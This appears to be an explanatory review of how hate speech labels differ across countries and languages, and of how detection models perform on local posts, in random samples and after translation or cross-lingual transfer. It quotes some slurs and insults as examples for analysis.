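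GPT-4 is now several generations old, and *CALM* (2026) describes a newer system, built on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and designed to take account of culture. It scored 85.3% on the American labels and 81.4% on the Singaporean ones, a gap of about four points, compared with about six for GPT-4. The comparison favours the newer system because its creators trained it for the task, while Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 only instructions. The paper's only GPT-4 figures are the ones from 2023, and it gives no CREHate results for the commercial models that have replaced GPT-4.

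Bui and colleagues found a more consistent lean toward American labels in five models that read both images and text. The models matched the American labels best in 42 of the 50 combinations of model, language and input type they tested. Switching the prompt to another country's language made little difference. Their best model agreed with the American labels 75.8% of the time on average and with the Indian ones 63.1%. Some gap is unavoidable when a model gives everyone the same answer. Americans and Indians agreed on 67% of the memes, so a model that matched every American label would match only 67% of the Indian ones.

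Some evidence suggests that newer models respond better when told which culture to consider. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) had Arabic speakers rate, from 1 to 5, how culturally appropriate models' answers to 1,623 prompts were, and trained a scoring model on the ratings. Telling the models to answer in line with Arabic values raised the average score of Google's Gemini 3.1 from 3.92 to 4.57 and GPT-5's from 3.62 to 4.15. This does not overturn the GPT-4 result, because writing an answer that suits an audience is a different task from predicting how that audience would label a post. CREHate is public, so anyone who plans to rely on a country name in a prompt can first use it to test whether that works on a current model.

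### Agreement within and between regions

CREHate covers five countries, three of them culturally similar. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covers 21, grouped into eight regions. Its 4,309 participants rated 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Participants also answered a 36-item questionnaire about their moral values, such as how much weight they give to protecting others from harm. The researchers recorded age, gender and social status, but not sexual orientation.

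They used three measures of agreement:

- In-group agreement compares the ratings of people from the same region. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it corrects for chance.
- Cross-group agreement makes the same comparison between people in the region and people outside it.
- The group association index is in-group agreement divided by cross-group agreement. A value above 1 means that people agree more with others from their own region than with outsiders.

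| Region | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| India and Singapore | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

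The index of 1.36 comes from two low levels of agreement. Agreement between people from sub-Saharan Africa was 0.14, which means that two of them disagreed 86% as much as they would by chance. One of them and an outsider disagreed 90% as much. In most regions, people agree more with each other than with outsiders, but they agree little in either case. One reason is that Davani and colleagues picked half of the comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary comments would probably be higher.

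Comments that mention a social group, such as Muslims, Jews or transgender people, divided the regions most. The majority votes of the eight regions had an average standard deviation of 0.47 on these comments, against 0.41 on comments selected for being divisive and 0.31 on those that expressed moral sentiments. In one comment, the writer complains about transgender athletes and students and blames feminism. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries called it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and both Asian regions did not. This matters for persecuted groups because regions disagree most about the kind of post that a hate speech model has to judge.

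Some of these differences may come from language. All the comments were in English, and many participants were not native speakers, although they had rated their own English as good. Yet participants in Oceania, North America and Western Europe were the most likely to answer that they did not understand a comment, doing so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. Perhaps people reading a second language are more likely to guess than to admit confusion. If so, some of their ratings are guesses, which the researchers could not remove as they did the "I do not understand" answers.

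### Do individuals differ more than countries?

The low agreement within regions supports an old objection to comparing labels by country, which is that individuals differ more than countries do. In *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) collected 18,125 toxicity ratings from crowd workers in 50 countries. They found highly significant differences between countries but greater variation between individuals, and concluded that systems for scoring hate should take account of the individual user.

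*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), a companion study of the D3CODE ratings by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, attributes 39.5% of the variance in the ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. The rest presumably comes from differences between comments and from people's reactions to particular ones. On these figures, knowing that someone is Brazilian helps very little in predicting how they will rate a comment.

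Individual differences account for about 11 times as much of the variance as country and region combined (39.5 ÷ 3.6), but an all-American annotator pool still isn't safe. Adding annotators from one country averages out their individual differences but not the tendency they share. Averaged over many posts, the ratings of 11 people from one country would have about as much error from their shared location as from their individual differences. With 100 people, location would be by far the larger source of error. Adding another hundred Americans would make the American average more precise without bringing it closer to the Indian average.

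Average ratings also differ significantly for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and the overall effect of region remains when the analysis controls for age, gender or social status. Participants in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina gave average ratings above 1.2, and those in China below 0.6. Davani and colleagues warn that the Chinese pool was unusual, with two-thirds of its members aged between 30 and 50. Half the participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, which narrowed the differences between regions somewhat, but they remained significant.

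A small country share can also hide large disagreements about particular posts. The 2.9% measures whether people in some countries give higher ratings overall. Suppose Kenyans find only posts 1 to 50 offensive and Canadians find only posts 51 to 100 offensive. The two countries' averages would be the same and the country share would be zero, even though they disagree about every post. Similarly, in D3CODE, Oceania and the region that includes China both averaged 0.80, but most people in Oceania found the comment about transgender athletes offensive and most in the other region did not.

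Davani and colleagues argue that a person's own moral values matter more than the values typical of the country, but their data show only that individual values matter. Someone who scored one point above the national average on care, the value of protecting others from harm, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of the national average was larger, at 0.27. It was not statistically significant, but with only 21 countries to compare, the estimate was bound to be imprecise.

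Salminen and colleagues recommend taking the individual user into account, which makes sense for a filter that each person can adjust. But deleting a post from a platform requires a shared standard, because the post disappears for everyone.

A finding about a country can fail to recur even among participants with similar backgrounds. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed D3CODE and three other English datasets with a method that shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero. They split the D3CODE participants into two random halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. Being Egyptian was linked to rating comments with abusive words differently in one half but not in the other. Care was the only personal characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves, while being Egyptian had an effect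 in combination with other characteristics, such as age.

Halving a sample makes every effect harder to detect, so an effect that fails to recur may still be real. Even so, a dataset builder who finds that Egyptians react differently to some kind of post should check the finding on a second group of Egyptians before building a model around it. Maurer and colleagues conclude that much of the variation comes from how individuals react to particular posts, so they suggest spending the annotation budget on many annotators from the relevant groups for contested posts and fewer for the rest.

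### Recent evidence from Asia and the Arab countries

Newer safety benchmarks, which test what language models write, also use judgements from people in different countries. For *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), teams in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote prompts that pair a short question with a picture. A user might ask "Should I gift this?" and attach a photo of a clock. The gift is harmless, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral. Three local raters judged whether each model's answer was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate.

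Each team wrote its own prompts, and fewer than 1% of the combinations of text and picture appear in more than one country, so the ratings can't show whether Indians and Koreans would judge the same answer differently. They do show that agreement among raters within a country can vary. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9 among the Singaporean raters, whereas Singaporeans had the lowest alpha in CREHate, 0.34. In South Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones, which different raters judged.

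Agreement within a country therefore depends heavily on the task, the instructions and the people hired. Parrish and colleagues' raters had detailed written standards and sometimes a law to apply, such as Singapore's ban on e-cigarettes. A low alpha in one study is not evidence that a country is unusually divided about hate speech.

The Arabic ratings that Altinisik and colleagues collected show the limits of treating a language, or a group of neighbouring countries, as one culture. The raters came from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria, and three of them rated each answer. Their ratings were usually fairly close, with 74.1% of pairs within one point of each other. But each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5, the lowest and highest scores, and in almost every case both raters gave coherent written reasons. They mostly disagreed about whether a good answer should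 take an explicitly Arab-Islamic position or present several views evenly. Agreement was lowest on gender (an alpha of 0.458) and politics (0.470).

Altinisik and colleagues set out to study norms that Arab societies broadly share, not differences among the five countries. Since the three raters of an answer typically came from different places, their disagreement could reflect differences between countries, within them, or both, and the averages don't show which. Someone building an Arabic dataset should record each annotator's country with their label, if that is safe, and recruit enough people from each country to compare countries.

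## Testing a model on posts from the country where it will be used

A model may misclassify a post that annotators in two countries label the same way, because the insult or the group it attacks never appeared in the model's training data. Parallel annotation can't reveal such errors. To find them, a user has to run the model on posts from the country where it will be used and compare its scores with labels from people who live there.

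### How errors arise within one language

Some insults are missing from the training data. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) gave Perspective API pairs of sentences that differed in one expression. The expressions included "presstitutes", a blend of "press" and "prostitutes" used to insult journalists on Indian social media; "madarchod", a Hindi swear word that Indians also use in English posts; and "Tamilian", a member of the Tamil ethnic group from southern India.

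| Expression | Toxicity score | Comparison in the same sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| presstitutes | 0.18 | prostitutes in the press | 0.71 |
| madarchod | 0.10 | motherfucker | 0.97 |
| Tamilian | 0.74 | Californian | 0.17 |

In the first two rows, Perspective missed an Indian insult but caught its equivalent in standard English. In the third, it gave a high score to a harmless sentence, "You are a Tamilian!" It also scored a prayer for suffering "muslims" at 0.67 and the same prayer for suffering "people" at 0.36. Members of a group presumably name it more often than outsiders do, so high scores for harmless mentions can silence the people a hate speech model is meant to protect.

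Other words exist in both countries but are more offensive in one than in the other. A model that has learned the British use of "Paki" would probably flag harmless posts in Pakistan. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to Nigerian tweets containing "ya kike", which means "how are you" in Hausa, because the second word happens to be spelled like an American slur for Jews.

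A model may also not recognise the target group. Nigerians use "herdsmen" only for Fulani herdsmen, so an attack on herdsmen there is an attack on an ethnic group. A model trained on American posts would probably treat the word only as the name of a job. *HERDPhobia* (2022), which presents a collection of Nigerian tweets labelled for hatred of Fulani herdsmen, reports no known earlier dataset on the subject.

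Local grammar and mixed languages cause further errors. Of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues collected from Nigerian users, 77% were in English, 7% in Nigerian Pidgin (a creole based on English) and 1% in a mixture of the two. One hateful example, "Nobody believes this ashawo woman", is in standard English except for "ashawo", which means "prostitute".

Users can look for words that change a model's scores before anyone has labelled a post. Ghosh and colleagues had Perspective score 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Mexico, Jamaica and the Philippines. For each country, they listed words that were characteristic of that country and unusually common in its high-scoring tweets. They then replaced "person" with each listed noun in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and recorded how much the score changed.

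Strong insults raised every sentence to a high score. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised mainly middling scores, which suggested that the model was treating an identity as an insult. Other words barely changed the scores. These included harmless words but also "congi", an insult for supporters of India's Congress Party that the model apparently did not recognise.

Finally, 25 people in each country rated how offensive the words were. As the researchers had predicted, the Indian raters found the "muslim" group no more offensive than the words that had barely changed the scores. The Nigerian raters found the corresponding group, which included "feminist", "africans" and "maggot", more offensive than predicted. Without local raters, the researchers would have counted all of these words as model errors.

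### Testing on random posts

A word list can show that a model makes errors, but measuring how often they occur in ordinary use requires posts that nobody selected for their content. HateDay, a 2025 dataset, contains 240,000 tweets chosen at random from all those posted on September 21, 2022. It has 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where Twitter users mainly wrote in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the researchers compared these labels with the scores of widely used detection models.

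Random sampling matters because most datasets contain a far higher share of hateful posts than real platforms do. According to Tonneau and colleagues, about 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets are hateful, compared with 0.16% of a random sample of Nigerian tweets. HateDay's country samples are not perfectly random, because the researchers could locate only the roughly one quarter of users who gave a location in their profiles.

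HateDay's main measure is average precision, which shows how well a model ranks hateful posts above the rest. To calculate it, sort the posts from the highest score to the lowest. At each hateful post, work out what share of the posts down to that point are hateful, then average these shares:

average precision = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + H/r_H) ÷ H

Here H is the number of hateful posts, r₁ is the rank of the first one, r₂ is the rank of the second, and so on. Suppose two posts out of ten are hateful. If the model ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75. If it ranks them fifth and tenth, its average precision is (1/5 + 2/10) ÷ 2 = 0.20, the same as the share of hateful posts. In a large collection, a random ranking scores about the same as the share of posts that are hateful.

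The models reached an average precision of 9.4% on HateDay's random tweets, 40% on academic datasets, and 87.2% on test cases that researchers wrote. A company that relied on either of the higher figures would badly underestimate the share of flagged posts that are false alarms.

When hateful posts are rare, even a fairly good model can have low precision. Suppose 60 of 30,000 tweets are hateful, and a model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. It flags 54 hateful tweets and 299 harmless ones, so its precision is 15%. If 31% of the posts were hateful, the same model would have a precision of 98%. The 15% figure is the one that describes a moderator's daily work, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model misunderstands the local language.

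### Why India scored higher than the United States

In HateDay, the best model for India scored 42.9%, while the best for the United States scored only 12.3%. If models mainly detected American hate speech, the U.S. score should have been the highest.

Much of this gap is because hateful tweets were rarer in the American sample. They made up about 1.7% of the Indian tweets (roughly 340) and 0.5% of the American ones (roughly 100). A random ranking would have scored about those percentages in each country, and both models scored about 25 times higher (42.9 ÷ 1.7 and 12.3 ÷ 0.5).

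Equal multiples of the base rate do not quite mean equal skill, because average precision cannot exceed 100%. A rough calculation treats the American score as the precision of a single batch of flagged tweets. The American sample had 199 other tweets for each hateful one. A batch with 12.3% precision has about 7, so the model has cut the ratio by a factor of 28. The Indian sample had 58 other tweets for each hateful one, and the same reduction would leave about 2, for a precision of 33%. On this estimate, the greater rarity of hate speech in the American sample accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 12.3% and 42.9%, and the models did somewhat better on Indian hate speech than on American.

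A later study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), largely confirms the pattern. It used 30,000 random tweets per country from the same day and counted a tweet as hateful only if it broke Twitter's policy at the time.

| Country | Hateful tweets | Share | Best model's average precision | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 167 | 0.56% | 28% | 50 |
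| Kenya | 59 | 0.20% | 10% | 51 |
| United States | 52 | 0.17% | 7% | 40 |
| Nigeria | 51 | 0.17% | 5% | 29 |

The shares of hateful tweets for India and the United States are only about a third of those in HateDay, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable. In the 2026 study, hate was about equally rare in Kenya, the United States and Nigeria, and the American score falls between the other two. With 50 to 60 hateful tweets per country, the differences between these three scores could easily be due to chance. The annotators also agreed less in Kenya and Nigeria (Fleiss' kappa of 0.51 and 0.53) than in the United States (0.64), and noisy labels lower any model's score.

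The rarity of hateful tweets does not explain every gap in scores. In the same study, the best model scored 2% in Turkish and 31% in French, although hateful tweets were nearly as common in Turkish as in French.

Perspective was the best model for India in the 2026 study, even though it failed to recognise "presstitutes". That word is an insult for journalists, and much hate speech may use plainer words. Perspective may also have done well because of a fault. If many hateful Indian tweets attack Muslims, a model that raises the score of any post mentioning Muslims will rank those tweets highly, along with harmless posts by Muslims about themselves. Users should therefore check false alarms separately on posts that mention each group.

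### Whether training data from the country helps

HateDay also examined why models did better in some samples than in others. Accuracy was higher where the groups attacked in the training data matched those attacked in real posts (a correlation of 0.76), but not where there was more training data. The correlation is imprecise because it rests on few data points. Even if the comparison covered all 12 samples, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.33 to 0.93. The correlation also does not prove that better coverage of targets causes better accuracy.

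Tonneau and colleagues provide stronger evidence from Nigeria because they changed the training data but not the underlying language model. They trained a separate copy of one multilingual model on each of four datasets, then tested each copy on posts held back from its own dataset and on 29,999 random Nigerian tweets.

| Training data | Average precision on held-back posts | Average precision on random Nigerian tweets |
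|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (American posts) | 84.2% | 0.6% |
| Nigerian tweets about a protest movement and the 2023 election | 70.5% | 1.9% |
| *HERDPhobia* (hatred of Fulani herdsmen) | 62.0% | 3.3% |
| *NaijaHate* (Nigerian tweets about many groups) | 79.0% | 22.5% |

The model trained on American posts had the best score on its own test and the worst on Nigerian posts. But models trained on two of the three Nigerian datasets also did poorly, and neither beat Perspective's 4.3%. The model trained on *HERDPhobia* missed other kinds of hate, such as hatred of women. A dataset about one persecuted group can help protect that group, but it is a poor basis for a general filter.

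Scores also depended on the underlying model, ranging from 0.2% to 34.0% on random tweets with the *NaijaHate* data. The best results came from a model trained on English tweets and from one that Tonneau and colleagues had trained further on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets.

HateDay seemed to confirm the value of local data. On its Nigerian tweets, a classifier trained on Nigerian data scored 30.9% and Perspective scored 8.6%. The researchers caution that part of the classifier's lead may come from the similar definitions of hate speech behind its training labels and HateDay's test labels. The same caution applies to the 22.5% in the table, because the same four Nigerians labelled both the *NaijaHate* training data and the random tweets.

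The Nigerian classifier lost its lead in the 2026 study. Tonneau and colleagues included a Nigerian classifier from the World Bank among their candidates for Nigeria, but Perspective scored highest with only 5%, so the Nigerian classifier must have scored about 5% or less. Perspective's score had fallen from 8.6%, and the same proportional drop would have left the Nigerian classifier at about 18%.

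The change of definition probably explains much of this. *NaijaHate* treats region of origin as a protected characteristic and gives "My hate for northern people keeps growing" as an example of hate speech. The 2026 study's definition lists race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not region within a country. A classifier that ranks attacks on northerners near the top will look accurate under the Nigerian definition but inaccurate under Twitter's. Chance may also have contributed, because only 51 Nigerian tweets counted as hateful.

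The results for Indian models in the 2026 study support the same conclusion. Perspective outperformed five models made for Indian languages or Indian English, all of which have "abusive" in their names. A model trained to detect abuse in general will rank many insults above hate speech, however well it handles the local language.

Local training data can therefore help a lot, but only if its labels follow the rules that the model will enforce. A Nigerian newspaper that wants to remove attacks on northerners should test models with labels that count such attacks as hate, even if the world's largest platforms do not. Someone who tests a local model against a definition from another country may reject the model for working as its creators intended.

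### How many posts a test needs

If 0.17% of posts are hateful, annotators would need to label about 59,000 random posts to find 100 hateful ones. With three annotators per post, that is about 176,000 labels. If each annotator labelled 100 posts an hour and earned $12 an hour, the wage Tonneau and colleagues paid in Nigeria, the labels would cost about $21,000.

Even 100 hateful posts are too few to test how well a model detects hate against one group. If a tenth of Nigeria's 51 hateful tweets attacked the Fulani, the model's recall for that group would be measured on about five tweets, and each tweet would change it by about 20 percentage points.

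A cheaper method is to label the posts that models score as most likely to be hateful. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau and colleagues ran ten models on 100 million tweets and labelled 200 tweets from near the top of each model's ranking. About half of the 2,000 pooled tweets were hateful.

The pooled sample can help a user choose between models, because it ranked them in roughly the same order as the random tweets did. But its scores cannot predict false alarms in ordinary use. The model trained on HateXplain scored 51.8% on the pooled sample and 0.6% on random tweets. The pooled sample also cannot reveal an insult that all ten models missed. To test a model for a persecuted group, a user could add posts that contain the group's local names and the insults its members know, and report the results for these posts separately from the random sample's.

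### Results for newer models

The open models in these tests are now old. For the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues chose up to five per language from Hugging Face, based on download counts as of August 2024. They found none for Kenya. Among the models that give a score, Perspective performed best in 11 of the 12 samples, all but the United States, but Jigsaw is about to close it. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with moving to another service. Current users will have to test a replacement on their own posts.

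Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, by giving it a definition of hate speech and asking for a yes or no on each tweet. The tweets were chosen at random, unlike the posts in GPT-4's test on CREHate. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets, but it also flagged so many non-hateful ones that its precision was very low. The researchers concluded that no model they tested could moderate hate speech reliably without human review.

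The prompt may have made GPT-5.1 look worse than it is, because it defined hate speech more broadly than the annotators' rules did. The prompt's definition included "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, and its list of identities included age, disability and caste. The annotators' definition required a direct attack or the promotion of violence, and it named fewer identities. A mildly hostile remark about old people, for example, would be hate speech only under the prompt, so some of GPT-5.1's apparent false alarms are probably correct by the definition it was given.

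OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with newer models, which may do better. Testers should give a model the same written rules that the annotators used. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no also helps, because a user can then calculate average precision and decide how many posts to send to human reviewers.

### The cost of human review

A model that can't be trusted to delete posts may still help decide which ones people should read first. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Many of the high-scoring tweets that weren't hateful were offensive, while others quoted hate speech to discuss it. A human reviewer can often recognize that such tweets aren't hateful.

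Each additional hateful post takes more reviewing to find than the last. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that reviewing the top 1% of Nigerian tweets would catch 60% of the hateful ones, and that reviewing 10% would catch 76%. Nigerians posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. If 0.16% of those were hateful, that would be roughly 1,470 a day.

| Tweets reviewed per day | Hateful tweets caught | Tweets reviewed per hateful tweet |
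|---|---|---|
| The first 9,200 | about 880 | 10 |
| The next 82,800 | about 240 | 350 |
| A random selection, for comparison | | 625 |

Beyond the first 1%, the ranking still helps, because a random selection from the remaining tweets would contain only about one hateful tweet in 1,550. But reviewers would have to read more than 30 times as many tweets to find each hateful one as they did in the first 1%. These estimates are based on only 49 hateful tweets, so the true figure for the first 1% could be between about 45% and 75%.

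The number of reviewers follows from the number of tweets:

reviewers = tweets per day × reviews per tweet ÷ reviews per person per day

Tonneau and colleagues assume that each person reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three people review every tweet. Reviewing the first 9,200 Nigerian tweets would then take about 35 reviewers each day, and reviewing 92,000 would take 345. With one review per tweet, the numbers would be 12 and 115, but nobody would catch a reviewer's mistake.

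Tonneau and colleagues simulated what Twitter's reported number of reviewers could achieve across the whole platform in six languages. If these reviewers had acted soon after each tweet appeared, they would have prevented 24.5% of the engagement (likes, replies and reposts) with hateful tweets on average, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. The staffing figures date from 2023, after the company had cut many jobs, so the team in place when the tweets appeared may have been larger.

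Twitter's actual record on removing hateful tweets was poor. Five months later, 15% of those from the four countries were gone through suspensions or deletions, including deletions by users. The share was 19% in India, 15% in the United States, 10% in Kenya and 8% in Nigeria. The Nigerian figure represents four tweets, too few to show that Twitter treated the country differently.

Preventing 80% of the engagement with hate in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or about $400 million a year. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 16.6%, or about $840 million. Preventing engagement is cheaper because 11% of the hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement, while two-thirds received none in their first ten minutes.

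The simulation ranks tweets in the queue by hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus engagement, so a tweet with no engagement gets a priority of zero, whatever its hate score. This is a drawback for people who are attacked directly. A threat in reply to one person may attract no likes, but that person will probably read it. A platform that adopts this ranking would need a separate queue for threats and for reports from the people they target.

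## Moving a model into another language

A Burmese or Urdu newspaper that wants to filter its readers' comments may find no good model for its language and few labelled posts with which to train one. It can borrow from English in three ways:

1. Translation. Software translates each comment into English, and an English hate speech model scores the result. The model needs no changes, but it never sees the original words.
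2. Direct transfer. Developers take a multilingual model, which has already learned from ordinary text in many languages and represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. They train it on labelled English posts and then run it on Burmese ones. The model reads the original words, but everything it has learned about hate comes from English examples. Researchers call this "zero-shot" transfer because the model has seen no labelled examples in the new language.
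3. Prompting. The user gives a large language model a definition of hate speech and the original comment, and asks for a label. This needs no labelled posts, but the model may know little of the language's slang, and the user can't see whose standards it applies.

### What translation removes and adds

In 2018 Reuters reported on a Burmese Facebook post that called for killing every "kalar" in Myanmar. The word is a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent. Facebook's translation tool rendered the post as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." An English hate speech model would give this sentence a low score, and improving the model would not help, because the translation had already removed the slur, the threat and the target.

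Translation software has improved a great deal since then, and a more likely error today is translating "kalar" as "Muslim". That would preserve the call for killing, but "A kalar has moved in next door" would become "A Muslim has moved in next door", which contains no insult.

Translation can also add an insult. Italians shout "porca puttana", literally "pig whore", much as English speakers shout "damn it". Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, cites a tweet that uses the phrase while asking how anyone can break a washing machine. A word-for-word translation would look like abuse of a woman.

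The choice of translator also affects how posts are labelled. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, translated 125 posts from Urdu datasets with both Google Translate and NLLB-200, a free translation model from Meta, and had three language models label both versions. Depending on the model, 14% to 23% of the posts received different labels in the two versions. Anyone who has tested a filter with one translator should therefore retest it before switching to another.

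Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether translating first helps. Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024), in *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, tested GPT on hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people in English, Italian, Chinese and a mixture of English and Tamil. Scores were lowest for the English-Tamil mixture. They found that further training on labelled posts helped in every language, while translation gave mixed results. But Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite a 2024 study of three South Asian languages with little data, in which prompting worked better on English translations than on the original text.

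### Whether labels survive translation

Some dataset builders translate labelled English posts into a new language and keep the labels, which assumes that people would judge both versions alike.

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked native German speakers who were fluent in English to each label 96 items as hateful or not, half in English and half in German. At least two weeks later, the participants labelled the same items again, with half of them switched to the other language. Experts had translated the items and tried to preserve how abusive each one was.

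The 22 participants who passed every attention check gave the same label both times to 76.9% of the items that switched language and 72.3% of those that did not. Switching language therefore did not make them less consistent. If the researchers had tested only the switched items, they might have blamed translation for the 23% of labels that changed, but participants also changed about 28% of labels when the language stayed the same.

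The participants' majority vote matched the dataset's original English label on 74.0% of items in English and 68.9% in German. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that translation adds some ambiguity, but with fewer than 100 items, the gap could easily be due to chance. The result is also a best case, since German and English are closely related and experts did the translating, so it doesn't justify machine-translating an American dataset into Urdu and keeping its labels.

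### Training in one language and testing in another

Nozza's experiment clearly shows how direct transfer fails, though it is now mainly of historical interest. She trained mBERT, an early multilingual model, on tweets in one language and tested it on tweets in another, using separate datasets for hate against women and against immigrants. She measured performance with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts, so a model has to do well on both to score well.

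| Test data | Trained on the same language | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Hate against women, Italian | 0.808 | 0.449 |
| Hate against women, Spanish | 0.839 | 0.546 |
| Hate against immigrants, Italian | 0.777 | 0.590 |
| Hate against immigrants, Spanish | 0.630 | 0.633 |

Much of the drop in performance on hate against women comes from swearing. The Italian test data contained 276 tweets with the swear phrase "porca puttana", none of them labelled as hatred of women, and the transferred model misclassified them all. This is presumably because it treated "puttana" like English words for prostitutes, which often mark an attack on a woman. The Italian training data included the phrase in harmless tweets, and the model trained on it classified nearly all such tweets correctly.

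The problem is smaller in ordinary use than the Italian figures suggest. About 29% of the test tweets contained this phrase or a similar one, partly because the tweets were collected by keyword. Such phrases would presumably be far less common in reader comments on an Italian newspaper's articles.

Adding a small amount of local data recovered much of the lost performance. A model trained on English and Spanish together scored 0.440 on the Italian tweets about women. Adding a random 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 tweets, raised the score to 0.660. So a team that can't afford a full dataset should still label a few dozen local posts, especially ones with common swear words.

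The same table shows that a model can transfer well for one target group and poorly for another, so a single successful transfer is weak evidence that English data is enough. In Spanish, the English-trained model detected hate against immigrants as well as the Spanish-trained one did, but it was far worse at detecting hate against women.

Models can also transfer poorly between countries that share a language. Castillo-López, Riabi and Seddah (2023), in *Analyzing Zero-Shot Transfer Scenarios across Spanish Variants for Hate Speech Detection*, built a dataset of tweets about immigrants in several varieties of Spanish. They found that models did worse on varieties missing from their training data, and that expressions of hate differ between regions. A model trained on data from Spain may therefore work poorly in Chile.

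### Test suites in many languages

A test suite is a set of short sentences with known answers. Each sentence checks one ability, such as telling an insult from a quotation of it. For *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native speakers write 36,582 sentences in ten languages, using an English suite as a starting point. They then tested a multilingual model they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets.

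The model's macro F1, out of 100, ranged from 71.5 in Mandarin to 58.1 in Hindi. Its scores for hateful sentences alone looked better, at 76 to 84, but about 70% of the sentences are hateful, and a model that flagged everything would score about 82. The harmless sentences are more informative. This table shows the percentage that the model correctly left alone:

| Harmless sentence | Italian | Mandarin | Hindi | Arabic |
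|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says something positive about a group | 81.4 | 75.7 | 40.0 | 47.6 |
| Uses profanity without hate | 79.0 | 74.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Quotes hate speech to condemn it | 37.9 | 43.9 | 17.1 | 10.3 |

A platform that deleted everything this model flagged would remove more than half of the positive Hindi and Arabic sentences about groups, and most of the replies that condemn hate.

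Röttger and colleagues suggest that transfer works better between related languages, which fits the results for Hindi and Arabic but not the one for Mandarin. They think Mandarin may have done well because the underlying model had read more of it. The Hindi sentences were also in the Latin alphabet, so some of the Hindi errors may come from the script and not the language. (HateDay also found better performance in European languages than in others.)

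Most of these faults did not show up when a model was tested on data from its own dataset. The model scored 84.7 on held-out tweets from its Spanish training dataset but 69.5 on the Spanish test suite, where it detected only 43% of the sentences with hateful slurs.

These suites mostly use one language per sentence, but many people mix two. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a suite for Hindi, added six kinds of multilingual test, and every model tested did very poorly on them.

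### Language models in languages with little data

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Southeast Asia. Two local experts per country used national laws to choose the groups to cover, such as people living with HIV in Vietnam and the Philippines. The researchers then prompted language models to classify the sentences. The table gives some of the F1 scores, out of 100. Gemma is an open model from Google, and its last row shows its scores after the researchers trained it on labelled social media posts from the region and elsewhere.

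| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Google's Gemini | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemma | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma after training | 81.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 88.7 |

Prompting a strong model can therefore work fairly well in languages that hate speech researchers have neglected. Tagalog had the lowest average score across the 12 models, but Thai was the weakest of these four languages for o3 and Gemini. Users should test the model they plan to use, since a language generally considered difficult may not be difficult for that model.

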